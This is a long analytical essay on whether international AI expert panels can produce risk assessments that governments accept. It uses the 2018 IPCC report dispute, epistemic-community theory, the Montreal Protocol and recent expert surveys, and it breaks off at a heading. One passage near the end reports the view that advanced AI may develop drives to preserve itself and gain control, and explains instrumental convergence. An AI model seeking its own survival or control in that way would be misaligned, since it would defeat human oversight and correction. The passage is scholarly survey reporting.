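# Whether international networks of AI experts can produce risk assessments that governments accept

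## What it means for a government to accept an expert assessment

Since 2023, scientists from many countries have written joint assessments of the risks of frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of work, unlike a tool built only to recognise faces or recommend videos. A system that was at the frontier in 2023 looks ordinary three years later. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses "advanced AI" to mean much the same thing as "frontier AI". It also gives a reason for governments to study the dangers together: AI products and the effects of accidents and misuse cross borders, so a state that regulates carefully at home may still suffer from what happens elsewhere.

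Four kinds of body now write such assessments or feed into them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and writes it with other authors. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes how the British government commissioned the report at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with support from twenty-eight countries and the European Union. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) consists of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced systems, and some of them cooperate in a network. In unofficial dialogues, which diplomats call track two, experts from rival states meet without speaking for their governments.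 People who design such bodies usually have in mind the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. It reviews published climate research, and its 195 member governments approve the summaries of its reports.

Whether these networks can produce risk assessments that governments accept depends on whether the experts can agree and whether governments will accept what they agree on. The experts can agree without all being alarmed. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a late 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that a useful consensus could be as simple as agreeing on what nobody knows yet.

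A process that does well on one of these two questions can do badly on the other. Pouget and colleagues argue that officials who help to draft an assessment are more likely to accept it, but that their presence slows the work and may dilute the findings. People use "accept" to mean several different things, which need to be distinguished before anyone can answer the second question.

### Assessing a risk and managing it

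A risk assessment describes what could go wrong, how likely that is, how bad it would be, and how sure the experts are. It does not recommend a response. Choosing a response is risk management, which also depends on matters where experts on the risk have no special authority, such as how much a country values a technology's benefits, what it can afford, and which harms its citizens will tolerate.

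Suppose an assessment gives a one in twenty chance each year that someone will use an AI system to bring down a power grid. One government might find this risk intolerable and require a licence for every new system. Another might decide that the economic gains justify the risk and spend money on back-up generators. Both could have accepted the assessment in full, so a difference in their policies does not by itself show that either rejects the science.

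Ho and colleagues built this separation into their proposals. A Commission on Frontier AI would build consensus on risks, while another institution would set and support standards. The commission could still study how risks may be managed, since it could assess what a measure would achieve without recommending it. The IPCC similarly holds that its reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Pouget and colleagues want AI assessments to follow that rule, partly to protect the scientists' credibility and partly to keep them out of international politics. The second aim is probably harder to achieve, as the IPCC's experience shows.

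### Four levels of acceptance

A government can do four things with an assessment, and each of them sometimes goes by the name of acceptance.

1. It can take part in making the assessment, by nominating experts, commenting on drafts or negotiating the text.
2. It can note or welcome the assessment once it exists.
3. It can endorse the findings, that is, adopt them as its own view of the facts.
4. It can act on the assessment, by changing a law, a budget or a negotiating position because of it.

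A government can accept an assessment at one level without accepting it at the others. It may take part to soften a text it does not intend to endorse. It may tighten its rules against a danger while its diplomats refuse to endorse the report that describes the danger, perhaps because they expect other states to quote the endorsement back at them in a later negotiation. It may also praise a report warmly and do nothing, which is the easiest course. Even at a single level, a government can have reservations. Ireland's representative on the expert panel for the first AI report took part in the work and then published a short dissent about the report's negative tone.

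### The 2018 dispute over the 1.5-degree report

The climate talks of December 2018 show nearly all of this. In December 2015, the parties to the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) adopted the Paris Agreement, with its goal of holding warming well below 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. In the same decision, they invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and on the emissions paths that could keep warming within that limit. According to the *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018* (2018) from Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, 91 authors and 133 contributing authors worked on the IPCC report, citing over 6,000 references and considering some 42,000 comments on the drafts.

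Governments then negotiated the summary for policymakers line by line in Incheon, South Korea, in the first week of October 2018. *New IPCC report on global warming of 1.5°C adopted* (Bose, 2018) reports that they finished twenty-two hours late. One of the longest disputes was about where assessment ends and management begins. The draft compared countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement with the 1.5°C goal. The Saudi delegation called this prescriptive and outside the report's mandate, while the Dutch delegation, supported by many others, said it was relevant to policy but not prescriptive.

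The Dutch seem to have had the stronger argument. The finding that the pledges add up to too much warming is a calculation and contains no instructions. But readers who already accept the goal will almost certainly see what follows from it, which may be why the passage was so contentious. Delegates kept the finding but dropped the official term for the pledges, and Saudi Arabia and Egypt asked for their opposition to be recorded.

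After the text was agreed, the American delegation announced that accepting the report did not mean endorsing it. E&E News' *Trump admin shrugs off warnings in U.N. climate report* quoted the State Department's explanation that governments had not discussed the chapters line by line and that the chapters remained their authors' responsibility. This is a fair description of how the IPCC handles chapters, but American delegates had vocally negotiated the summary themselves. Bose reported that they justified not endorsing the summary by saying it rests on chapters nobody had negotiated.

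When governments approve a report by consensus, a delegation that stops objecting counts as agreeing, whatever it believes. Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science* reported that the Saudis lifted their hold on the summary when they faced being singled out as the only country blocking it. Approval on those terms is good evidence that a government did not want to stand alone, but much weaker evidence that it believed what it approved.

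Two months later the parties to the convention met in Katowice, Poland. On 8 December their scientific advisory body considered draft conclusions that would "note" the report. The Maldives, speaking for the small island states, asked for "welcome" instead. The European Union, the group of least developed countries, Norway, Canada, South Africa and many others supported the change. Their plainest argument, reported in Climate Home News' *Climate science on 1.5C erased at UN talks*, was that the parties had commissioned the study themselves.

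Press accounts, including Carbon Brief's *COP24*, name four states as opposed: Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 8 December 2018* (2018) lists only Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia as opposed, and has the United States remarking separately that the IPCC's acceptance of the report did not imply an American endorsement. The State Department's explanation shows that four is the right count. A spokesman told Scientific American that the United States would note the report and thank the scientists but would not welcome it, "as that would denote endorsement of the report".

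After a huddle, the parties considered a compromise that would welcome the effort of the IPCC's experts, but many refused it. The body then invoked rule 16, which carries an unsettled item over to the next session, so neither verb went into the record for the moment. Carbon Brief attributes this step to the countries most vulnerable to climate change, which were the report's strongest supporters and preferred no text to a weak one.

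In the second week of the 2018 UN climate conference in Katowice, ministers from Sweden and Costa Rica took over talks on how to respond to the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–15 December 2018* (2018). In their decision of 15 December, the parties welcomed "the timely completion" of the report and invited one another to use the information in it, as recorded in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-fourth session* (2019). C2ES's *Outcomes of the U.N. Climate Change Conference in Katowice* adds that the final text left out an earlier passage summarising the report's key findings.

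Before the parties adopted the wording, Camilla Born of the think tank E3G told CNN that it was an elegant compromise, because it welcomed the fact that the scientists had finished on time and made no political judgement on the value of their work. Her description fits the sentence on timely completion. But in the sentence just before it in the final decision, the parties thanked the IPCC for a report "reflecting the best available science", which comes fairly close to a judgement of value, and none of the four reluctant states blocked it.

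Taken literally, welcoming a report does not commit a state to any of its findings, so "welcome" belongs with "note" on the second of the four levels. American diplomats nevertheless treated "welcome" as a form of endorsement, and the states that fought for the word apparently wanted it because they understood it in much the same way. Since the meaning of such a verb depends on how the negotiators understand it, readers can judge how far a government has accepted an assessment only by reading that government's explanations along with the agreed text.

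The United States consistently declined to endorse the report, though it took part in making it and was ready to note it. Saleemul Huq, a Bangladeshi climate researcher, told Scientific American that he found it amazing for countries to accept a report in October and decline to acknowledge it in December. His complaint is reasonable if approving the report in October meant agreeing with its findings, but the United States had denied from the start that it did.

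### The causal test

The fourth level raises its own difficulty, because a state may act against a danger after a report on it appears, but for reasons unrelated to the report. Any claim that the report influenced the state therefore depends on whether the state would have done the same without it.

The American response to the 1.5-degree report clearly shows that a government can claim some action on a danger without endorsing a report about it or acting because of it. Government spokespeople declined to endorse the findings and pointed to the country's record in cutting emissions. ThinkProgress' *Trump administration reacts to landmark climate change report with a shrug* quoted the Environmental Protection Agency's figure, a fall of 14 percent since 2005, and the American Institute of Physics carried a similar statement about the years 2005 to 2017. The report did not cause that fall, because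 it was only published in October 2018.

In the 2018 Katowice decision, the parties thanked the IPCC for its report and asked countries to submit new or updated climate pledges by 2020. They had made almost the same request, word for word, in Paris in 2015, before the IPCC had begun work on the report, so they would have made it anyway. Midway through the Katowice talks, Ronny Jumeau, a negotiator for Seychelles, complained that "people are negotiating as if the 1.5 report never came out". He was not a neutral observer, but the text on pledges supports his complaint.

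Jumeau also said that the report was written because the vulnerable countries persisted. The island states already wanted a 1.5°C goal, and they requested the report to support that goal. If they later cite the IPCC when pressing for deeper cuts, that shows the report is useful to them as an argument, but it is little evidence that the report changed their minds.

The same caution applies to the sceptics. Alden Meyer of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, attributed the Saudi objections to oil sales. The Saudi delegation cited gaps in the research on the costs of limiting warming. That objection had some basis, since the summary acknowledged that the literature on total costs was limited and did not assess it. But a gap in the research on costs is no reason to doubt the findings about heat or sea level. If prior interests determined the positions on both sides,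 the report cannot have changed either position much, at least in its first ten weeks.

Nobody can observe what a government would have done without the report, so the evidence on the causal test is always indirect. Dates can rule out an assessment as the cause of a measure, as they do for the American emission cuts. If a measure uses a number or distinction that first appeared in the assessment, that is evidence of the assessment's influence. Internal papers in which officials give the assessment as their reason are stronger evidence than speeches, because a minister can cite a report to support a decision made for other reasons.

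An expert assessment and a law may also have a common cause. If an AI system does serious damage, scientists will write about it and legislators will pass laws about it, but the scientists' work may have no influence on those laws.

The test can also understate an assessment's influence. An assessment may gradually change what officials and voters take for granted, which can take longer than ten weeks. And a government that leaves its rules unchanged after a warning appears to have ignored the experts, when it might have loosened those rules without the warning.

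## Epistemic communities and the conditions for their influence

Political scientists use the theory of epistemic communities, from the Greek word for knowledge, to explain when experts are likely to change government policy. Sociologists used the term first, and Peter Haas, a scholar of international relations, gave it its usual meaning in a 1992 special issue of the journal *International Organization*.

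### What makes a group an epistemic community

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals who have recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy there. Its members share four things:

- values, which give them a reason to act together;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problem, and so about which policies would change it;
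- tests of validity, meaning the standards by which they decide among themselves which claims are sound;
- a policy aim, which they pursue because they think people will be better off for it.

Members of an epistemic community need not be natural scientists, and their beliefs may be wrong. Haas studied the political influence of advice, and he treated expert knowledge as beliefs that experts accept for now and may improve over time. Evidence that experts influenced governments therefore does not show that the governments were wise to listen.

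An epistemic community's shared policy aim is in tension with the separation of risk assessment from risk management. Experts who want a particular policy can describe a danger without recommending that policy, but a government that knows what they want may suspect that they shaped the description to support it.

Haas used M. J. Peterson's study of whaling, from the same special issue, to distinguish an epistemic community from an interest group. The whale biologists formed an epistemic community, while the managers of the whaling industry were an economic interest group and the environmentalists were a lobbying coalition. The difference matters most when the evidence changes. Haas expected an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined its causal beliefs, whereas a whaling company wants to sell whale products whatever the biologists find.

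Economists belong to one profession and share methods and much of their knowledge, but they do not all want the same policies. Those who do, such as the followers of John Maynard Keynes, can form an epistemic community within the profession. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) gives "Free Tibet" activists, who act from moral conviction, as an example of an advocacy network. They may take advice from human rights lawyers, who might themselves be an epistemic community, but the activists did not come together because of professional expertise.

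Few researchers check whether a group fits the definition. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 works that cite Haas's article, most of which use the term loosely for any experts who advise on policy. Those who look closely find that experts' politics affect their advice. Dunlop describes a 2007 survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union by Mitchell and colleagues, who concluded that the scientists' policy preferences depended partly on their left-right politics and their country. Ronald Krebs, one of the critics whom Cross answers, suspects that members of epistemic communities may simply be pursuing their careers or reflecting their country's strategic interests.

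This is a difficulty for Haas, who expects members' shared beliefs to outweigh such pressures. But scientists who disagree about policy may still agree about the facts, so anyone assessing whether a group of experts agrees should ask about causes and policies separately.

### How experts come to influence governments

The process Haas described begins with uncertainty, when leaders face a problem they do not understand and their success in dealing with it depends partly on what other states do. He meant uncertainty about physical or social processes, such as how a gas behaves in the upper atmosphere. Politicians have their own rules of thumb for guessing a rival's intentions, so they do not need experts for that. Leaders often fail to notice how little they understand until something goes wrong. Sometimes experts make them notice, when newspapers report a finding and the public wants a response.

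Leaders then turn to specialists, who interpret the problem by explaining how the process works and what is likely to follow from each course of action, including who would gain and who would lose. They may connect the problem to others that the government had kept separate, or rule out some options as unworkable. This can change what a government thinks it wants. For example, a government may want both healthy citizens and a profitable chemical industry, and not know that the two conflict until a chemist explains why.

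Finally, the specialists gain posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and the secretariats of international bodies. There they can brief ministers, draft rules and persuade their counterparts abroad. Their view becomes part of how the office works, so it can outlast the crisis. Haas thought the growth of the modern state had created many more openings for such people. By his figures, the number of ministries rose from 850 in about 70 independent countries in 1950 to 2,500 in 140 countries in 1975. Between 1972 and 1982, 118 countries set up agencies for the environment and natural resources.

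Trade in services, such as banking and insurance, is a good example. William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis studied it for the special issue, and Cross summarises their findings. At first governments did not talk about services as trade, and they thought opening these markets was risky. A network of services experts persuaded them that it would benefit the public, and the subject became part of the world trade negotiations. The experts seem to have changed what governments wanted, but their influence faded once governments had taken up the idea.

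### The argument in four premises

Haas's account amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. Governments are uncertain about a problem and seek advice on it.
2. The experts agree about the problem.
3. The experts' advice has a channel to the people who decide.
4. The agreed account changes what states take their interests to be.

If all four are true, states should come to see the problem as the experts do and adjust their policies in similar ways. In terms of the four levels of acceptance, they would endorse the findings and often act on them.

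The conclusion is only probable. Haas accepted that the distribution of power between states limits what experts can achieve, and that domestic politics can too. Experts also do not always favour cooperation. When specialists studied international agreements to manage trade in commodities, they agreed that states would gain nothing by acting together, and the attempts at coordination collapsed. The experts may have been very influential in that case, even though it produced no treaty.

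A government can be uncertain without wanting an answer. Haas drew on two schools of thought about how leaders respond to uncertainty. Organisation theorists expect leaders to look for information and defer to whoever can give credible technical advice. Writers on politics expect them to defer only to advice that serves ends they already have. Leaders may also ask for advice to justify a decision, to spread the blame if it fails, or to delay deciding. Haas replied that leaders in a crisis may not know which course is in their own political interest, in which case they have less reason to prefer one answer to another.

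Haas compromised least on the premise that experts must agree. As Dunlop reads him, a community that cannot settle a serious challenge to its causal beliefs should withhold its advice, because it has nothing authoritative left to offer. Haas noted that when experts split into camps, politicians tend to settle the issue on political grounds. In studies of growth hormones for livestock and a hormone that raises milk yields, Dunlop found one community of experts in the United States and another in the European Union. The two interpreted the same evidence differently, and governments used them to justify different policies. So experts who agree with each other can still deepen a dispute between governments if they all come from one side of it.

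David Toke and Ronald Krebs criticize the theory for assuming that experts can always get a hearing. Cross answers that many epistemic communities are already inside governments, which is a good answer for those communities. For the rest, she lists conditions identified by earlier studies. Experts have more influence if they can reach all the important decision-makers, if they enter the debate while others are still defining its terms, and if they are more united than their competitors. They also have more influence when the problem concerns nature rather than society, when they have respected quantitative data, and when their proposals fit the norms of existing institutions.

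The premise about interests is the hardest to establish. Krebs accepts that leaders listen to experts on technical questions, such as the effects of pollution, but doubts that leaders learn about the basic issues of international politics from them. A government may also welcome an expert account because it supports what the government already wanted, as the small island states did with the IPCC's report on 1.5°C.

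### Independence, cohesion and alliances

According to Cross, Haas argued in a 2004 article, *When does power listen to truth?*, that expertise has the most power when people believe the experts have integrity and are free from political interference. He also thought that scientists have more prestige than other experts because of the scientific method, peer review and publication.

This is hard to reconcile with part of the 1992 account, in which experts gain lasting influence by taking official posts. An expert who works in a ministry has easy access to the minister, but other governments may assume that she represents the minister's views. To avoid this, experts could reach their agreement outside government and bring it in afterwards. That could work within a single country, but it is much harder to arrange in an international assessment, where governments choose some of the experts.

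Cross's main revision is to argue that epistemic communities vary in strength, and that the more cohesive ones are likely to have more influence. She would measure cohesion by how members were selected and trained, the frequency and quality of their meetings, the professional norms they share, and how far they have a common culture. She gives considerable weight to informal meetings in small groups, because people who know each other well can get past an initial disagreement.

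Cross also argues that scientists have no special claim to form epistemic communities, because generals, diplomats, judges and bankers have expertise of their own. Nukhet Sandal has made the case for clergy in South Africa and Northern Ireland. One of Cross's examples is the European Union's Military Committee, which consists of senior officers from the member states. They told her that they agree easily on military advice because their training and careers are similar. When a government sends firm instructions that go against the group's consensus, its senior officer often stays away and sends a deputy to read out the instructions.

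The officers come from friendly states, however, which could explain why they get along and why their governments take their advice. Cohesion among experts from rival states, such as the American and Soviet specialists in nuclear arms control, would be a harder test. Cohesion also has a drawback. Haas wrote that members' ties to one another strengthen their commitment and inhibit them from later giving up the beliefs they share. If so, a close-knit community might not withdraw from the debate when the evidence turns against it, as Haas expects epistemic communities, unlike interest groups, to do.

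Cross also disagrees with Haas about uncertainty. Haas thought leaders seek new ideas mainly after a crisis. Cross thinks uncertainty is the normal state of international politics, so experts are always at work and often change policy gradually. A crisis may make governments more likely to consult experts, but not necessarily more likely to follow their advice. Experts may also need to have earned a reputation before a crisis to be heard during it. Cross is probably right, but her view makes the first of the four premises easier to satisfy and therefore less useful for predicting when experts will succeed.

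James Sebenius raised a different objection in the 1992 special issue, arguing that experts may get their way by bargaining. They start with the people who already believe them and make deals with others until they have a coalition large enough to win. Their influence then comes partly from their allies. Persuasion and alliances both played a considerable part in the effort to protect the ozone layer, which Haas studied for the same issue.

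### The ozone layer

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer and damage crops. In 1970 and 1971, the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen warned that rising levels of nitrous oxide might thin the layer. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, gave a similar warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing breaks them down near the ground. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine, and a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

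For the next ten years, the prediction that CFCs would deplete ozone remained unconfirmed, and estimates of the loss kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 7 percent in 1976, more than 16 percent in 1979, and 2 to 4 percent in 1984. Governments had a decent excuse to wait for better numbers, but the United States banned non-essential aerosol products containing CFCs in 1978, according to a timeline from Duke University.

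In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, the British Antarctic Survey published measurements from Halley Bay showing that ozone there in the southern spring had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. Models had not predicted this "ozone hole", and nobody yet knew whether CFCs were responsible. Negotiators agreed to leave it out of their discussions. Scientists flew aircraft into the hole in August and September 1987 and found strong evidence that chlorine was the cause, but they announced their results only after governments had signed a treaty. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003) also reports that scientific understanding changed in major ways after the treaty was adopted.

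When governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, experts broadly agreed on how CFCs could destroy ozone and that continued growth in their use was dangerous. They did not agree on how much ozone the world would lose, and they could not yet prove that CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. If the theory of epistemic communities explains the treaty, the agreement it requires among experts can be fairly limited.

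The ozone experts had unusually direct access to officials. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists people whom Haas counted as members of this community, including Molina, Rowland and Crutzen, Joseph Farman of the British Antarctic Survey, and physicists at Harvard and NASA. It also includes two US State Department officials, John Negroponte and Richard Benedick, the second of whom led the American delegation in the ozone talks. Robert Watson of NASA coordinated an international assessment, published in 1986, which gave the delegations a common account of the science. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, credits the members with gathering information, passing it to governments and CFC manufacturers, and helping both form their policies.

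If Benedick, the chief American negotiator, is counted as a member of the community, then the community influenced the American delegation almost by definition. A better test is whether it persuaded people outside it. In the spring of 1987, several senior officials, including Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, opposed strict controls, but President Reagan decided in favour of the negotiators. His decision is better evidence of the community's influence, though he may have had reasons other than the science.

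The Montreal Protocol, signed by governments on 16 September 1987, required developed countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by 1999. Developing countries got an extra ten years. The treaty relies directly on the science. It gives each chemical a number for its power to destroy ozone, and countries multiply their quantities by that number to work out whether they have complied. The halving, however, was a political compromise between the Americans, who had asked for cuts of up to 95 percent, and the European Community, which had wanted to do much less.

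### Substitutes, industry and framing

The main rival explanation is that the treaty was convenient. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that ozone depletion was better suited to a technological solution than many other environmental problems, which gave companies a central role. He accepts that regulation pushed firms to innovate, but thinks scholars who focus on states have neglected the power of the firms that control the technology.

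The conduct of DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, gives this view some support. The company had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s. In 1986 it announced that it could accept international limits and said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. An international treaty would also bind its foreign competitors, who had not faced an aerosol ban like the American one. On this view, the United States pressed for a treaty because its industry could accept one, and the scientists provided a good public reason.

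Interests are not a complete alternative explanation, because the experts had already helped to define them. Without the work of Molina and Rowland, nobody would have had an interest in replacing a cheap and stable chemical. The Environmental Protection Agency relied on the atmospheric models when it estimated that the benefits of controls, mostly avoided cancers, would far exceed the costs. It is still disputed how much the experts contributed beyond that, for instance to the date of the treaty and the depth of the cuts.

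Haas claimed that they contributed to both. He answered the argument from industry by saying that the community influenced DuPont as well as the American government, and that other governments and firms faced a different situation once these two had changed position. He also observed that the companies' own atmospheric scientists kept to their scientific beliefs when these conflicted with their employers' immediate economic needs. His answer is reasonable, but it concedes something to the critics. If other countries changed position because the largest producer and the largest economy had done so, the experts persuaded only a few key actors, and the others followed because of power and trade. The Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join whatever they thought of the science.

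Karen Litfin objected in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the American and European delegations drew different conclusions from the same scientific assessments. Many of the scientists were reluctant to recommend policies. In her account, a good deal depended on people she called knowledge brokers, often officials at the Environmental Protection Agency, who turned findings into arguments. For example, they talked more about the total amount of chlorine in the atmosphere, which would certainly rise if emissions continued, than about the forecasts of ozone loss, which kept changing. The ozone hole was officially outside the talks, but it also made a cautious policy seem sensible.

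Haas's framework can accommodate much of this. He had already written that experts provide interpretations rather than raw data, and that ideas would be "sterile without carriers". He could count Litfin's brokers as members of the community if they shared its beliefs and aims. But the more people the community includes, the less the theory explains. If every official who used the science effectively were a member, the theory would amount only to the claim that the people who argued for the treaty helped bring it about. Litfin's account seems better at explaining why the same assessment led to different positions, and Haas's at explaining how the Americans came to hold theirs.

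Much of the treaty's history comes from people who took part in it. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (Canan, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) describes the issue's contributors as scientists, diplomats, regulators, activists and scholars closely involved in protecting the ozone layer and the climate. They know the case very well, but people in their position might overestimate what expertise achieved.

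### Evidence that would separate influence from convenience

Haas recommended comparing countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not, and comparing each before and after the experts became involved. He also suggested asking which credible outcomes their influence had ruled out. For ozone, the comparison between countries does not settle much. The United States had more of the experts and pushed harder for controls, while Britain and France had fewer and resisted. But Britain and France also had chemical companies that wanted to keep exporting CFCs, and the United States had already given up most CFC aerosols, so the difference could reflect either the experts' influence or how convenient controls were for each country. It would be more useful to compare countries with similar industries but different access to the experts.

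Timing can be more revealing if the science changes while the costs stay the same. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman told a group of American senators that the evidence did not justify a dramatic cut in CFCs. On 15 March, an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere too and that CFCs were probably the main cause of the Antarctic hole. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Substitutes cannot have become much cheaper in under three weeks. DuPont already expected the treaty to halve its market, so giving up the rest cost it less than it would have in 1985, but the new finding is still the most plausible reason it changed its mind. This is probably the best evidence of expert influence in the case, although the decision was made by a company and came after the treaty.

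In other cases, experts agree and have a channel to governments, but substitutes are poor. Governments later added methyl bromide, an ozone-destroying pesticide, to the Montreal Protocol with the same kind of scientific advice. Developed countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, but American strawberry growers said they had no adequate replacement, and the United States obtained exemptions for them for years afterwards. Climate change is a larger example. Many negotiators and campaigners moved on to it from ozone expecting it to go much the same way, but fossil fuels were far harder to replace.

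These cases suggest that how much governments stand to lose by acting on advice strongly affects whether they take it, though they might have done even less without the advice. Clear evidence of influence would be a case in which a government changed its position soon after receiving an assessment, even though it stood to lose something by changing, no new substitute had appeared, and no other state had offered it anything in return. Internal papers that cite the assessment as the reason would be most convincing if they were written before the decision.

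## Whether AI experts agree enough to count as one community

Haas defines an epistemic community as a group whose members share values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy aim. It was fairly clear who the ozone experts were, but it is less clear who the AI experts are, because someone who trains language models may know little about viruses or power grids, and someone who studies the misuse of AI may never have trained a model. Surveys of "AI experts" have sampled both kinds of people, which is partly why the surveys' results differ.

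### Causal beliefs

Three recent surveys asked experts how much harm AI is likely to cause. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. To qualify, people needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI governance and risk. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts included staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes and policymakers from national governments.

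The panel surveyed by Saeri and colleagues is made up of specialists in risk, and people who worry about AI are more likely to take up that work. Some also nominated themselves through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may be more concerned about AI than experts in general. They add that specialists often give extreme outcomes a much higher probability than forecasters with a good record do.

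The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a more mixed group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists, who answer questions every month. The institute puts the same questions to the public and to "superforecasters", who have predicted events unusually well in the past. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their answers from May and June 2026.

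AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys AI researchers whether or not they work on risk. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers people who had published at leading AI venues. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and about 10 percent replied. The researchers answered in December 2024, but the project didn't publish the results until September 2026, after nearly two years of rapid progress. The survey probably includes too few people from the companies that build frontier AI, since those companies now publish less.

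| Survey | Event | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy, from one kind of risk | 2030 | Mean of 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities", the highest of the 24 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Median of 62% |
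| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of the world's people | 2030 | Median of 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if it is rapid |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The same | 2100 | Median of 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| AI Impacts, as reported by Portfolio | Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of power | No date | Median of 10%, mean of 18.3% |

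The figures of 21.5 percent and 0.08 percent do not necessarily conflict, because they describe very different events. In the Delphi study, a loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe even if nobody dies. The team first set that threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year.

A fairer comparison uses the forecasting panel's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion. Its experts gave no more than a one-in-four chance of such an event by 2031. The Delphi panel gave nearly as high a figure for a single kind of risk by 2030. Its threshold for deaths was much higher, although it also counted harms that the forecasting panel did not. So the risk specialists do seem more worried than the mixed panel. This could be because they know more about the dangers or because worried people become risk specialists, and the surveys cannot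 separate these explanations.

Estimates also vary widely around these averages. The commentator Richard Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 25 percent or more. Whether this gap matters depends on the decision, so his conclusion that the field cannot agree on anything goes too far. A 1 percent chance of human extinction would justify a good deal of testing and research, but it might not justify halting the technology. To decide on a halt, a government would need to know whether 1 percent or 25 percent is nearer the truth.

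Critics also doubt that the question measures a settled belief. On the 2023 round, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the objection that asking people for the probability of extinction encourages them to take the idea seriously. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that everyone who completed the survey was asked about the subject in two differently worded questions, and that all the versions got similar answers. This is a good answer to the charge that one odd phrase produced the result, but a weaker one to the charge that any question about extinction suggests the idea. Portfolio mentions another study, which asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern. Only 3 percent named existential risk. The two findings are compatible, since people can think a disaster is possible without it being their main concern.

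Researchers agree more about harms people cause with AI. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 percent rated the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, a substantial or extreme concern, while 46 percent said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. But agreement weakens again when experts have to choose among dangers. Saeri and colleagues asked their whole panel to pick three top concerns, and the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was on only 26.8 percent of the lists.

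Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined the beliefs behind experts' estimates of AI risk. The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Their answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw future AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can switch off if it misbehaves. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives to preserve itself and gain control. This disagreement about causes matters because an off switch is an adequate safeguard only if the first view is right.

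In Field's sample, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, so a government learns little from hearing that most experts are "concerned".

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. In the survey, 63 percent of respondents knew little or nothing of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like survival, because survival helps with almost any goal. People who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief.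 The causation could also run the other way, since people who find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. Field also gave respondents short passages, some of them arguing for AI risk, and found no clear change in their views. If ignorance were the main cause of the disagreement, the passages should have shifted some views, though one short passage is a weak test.

### Tests of validity

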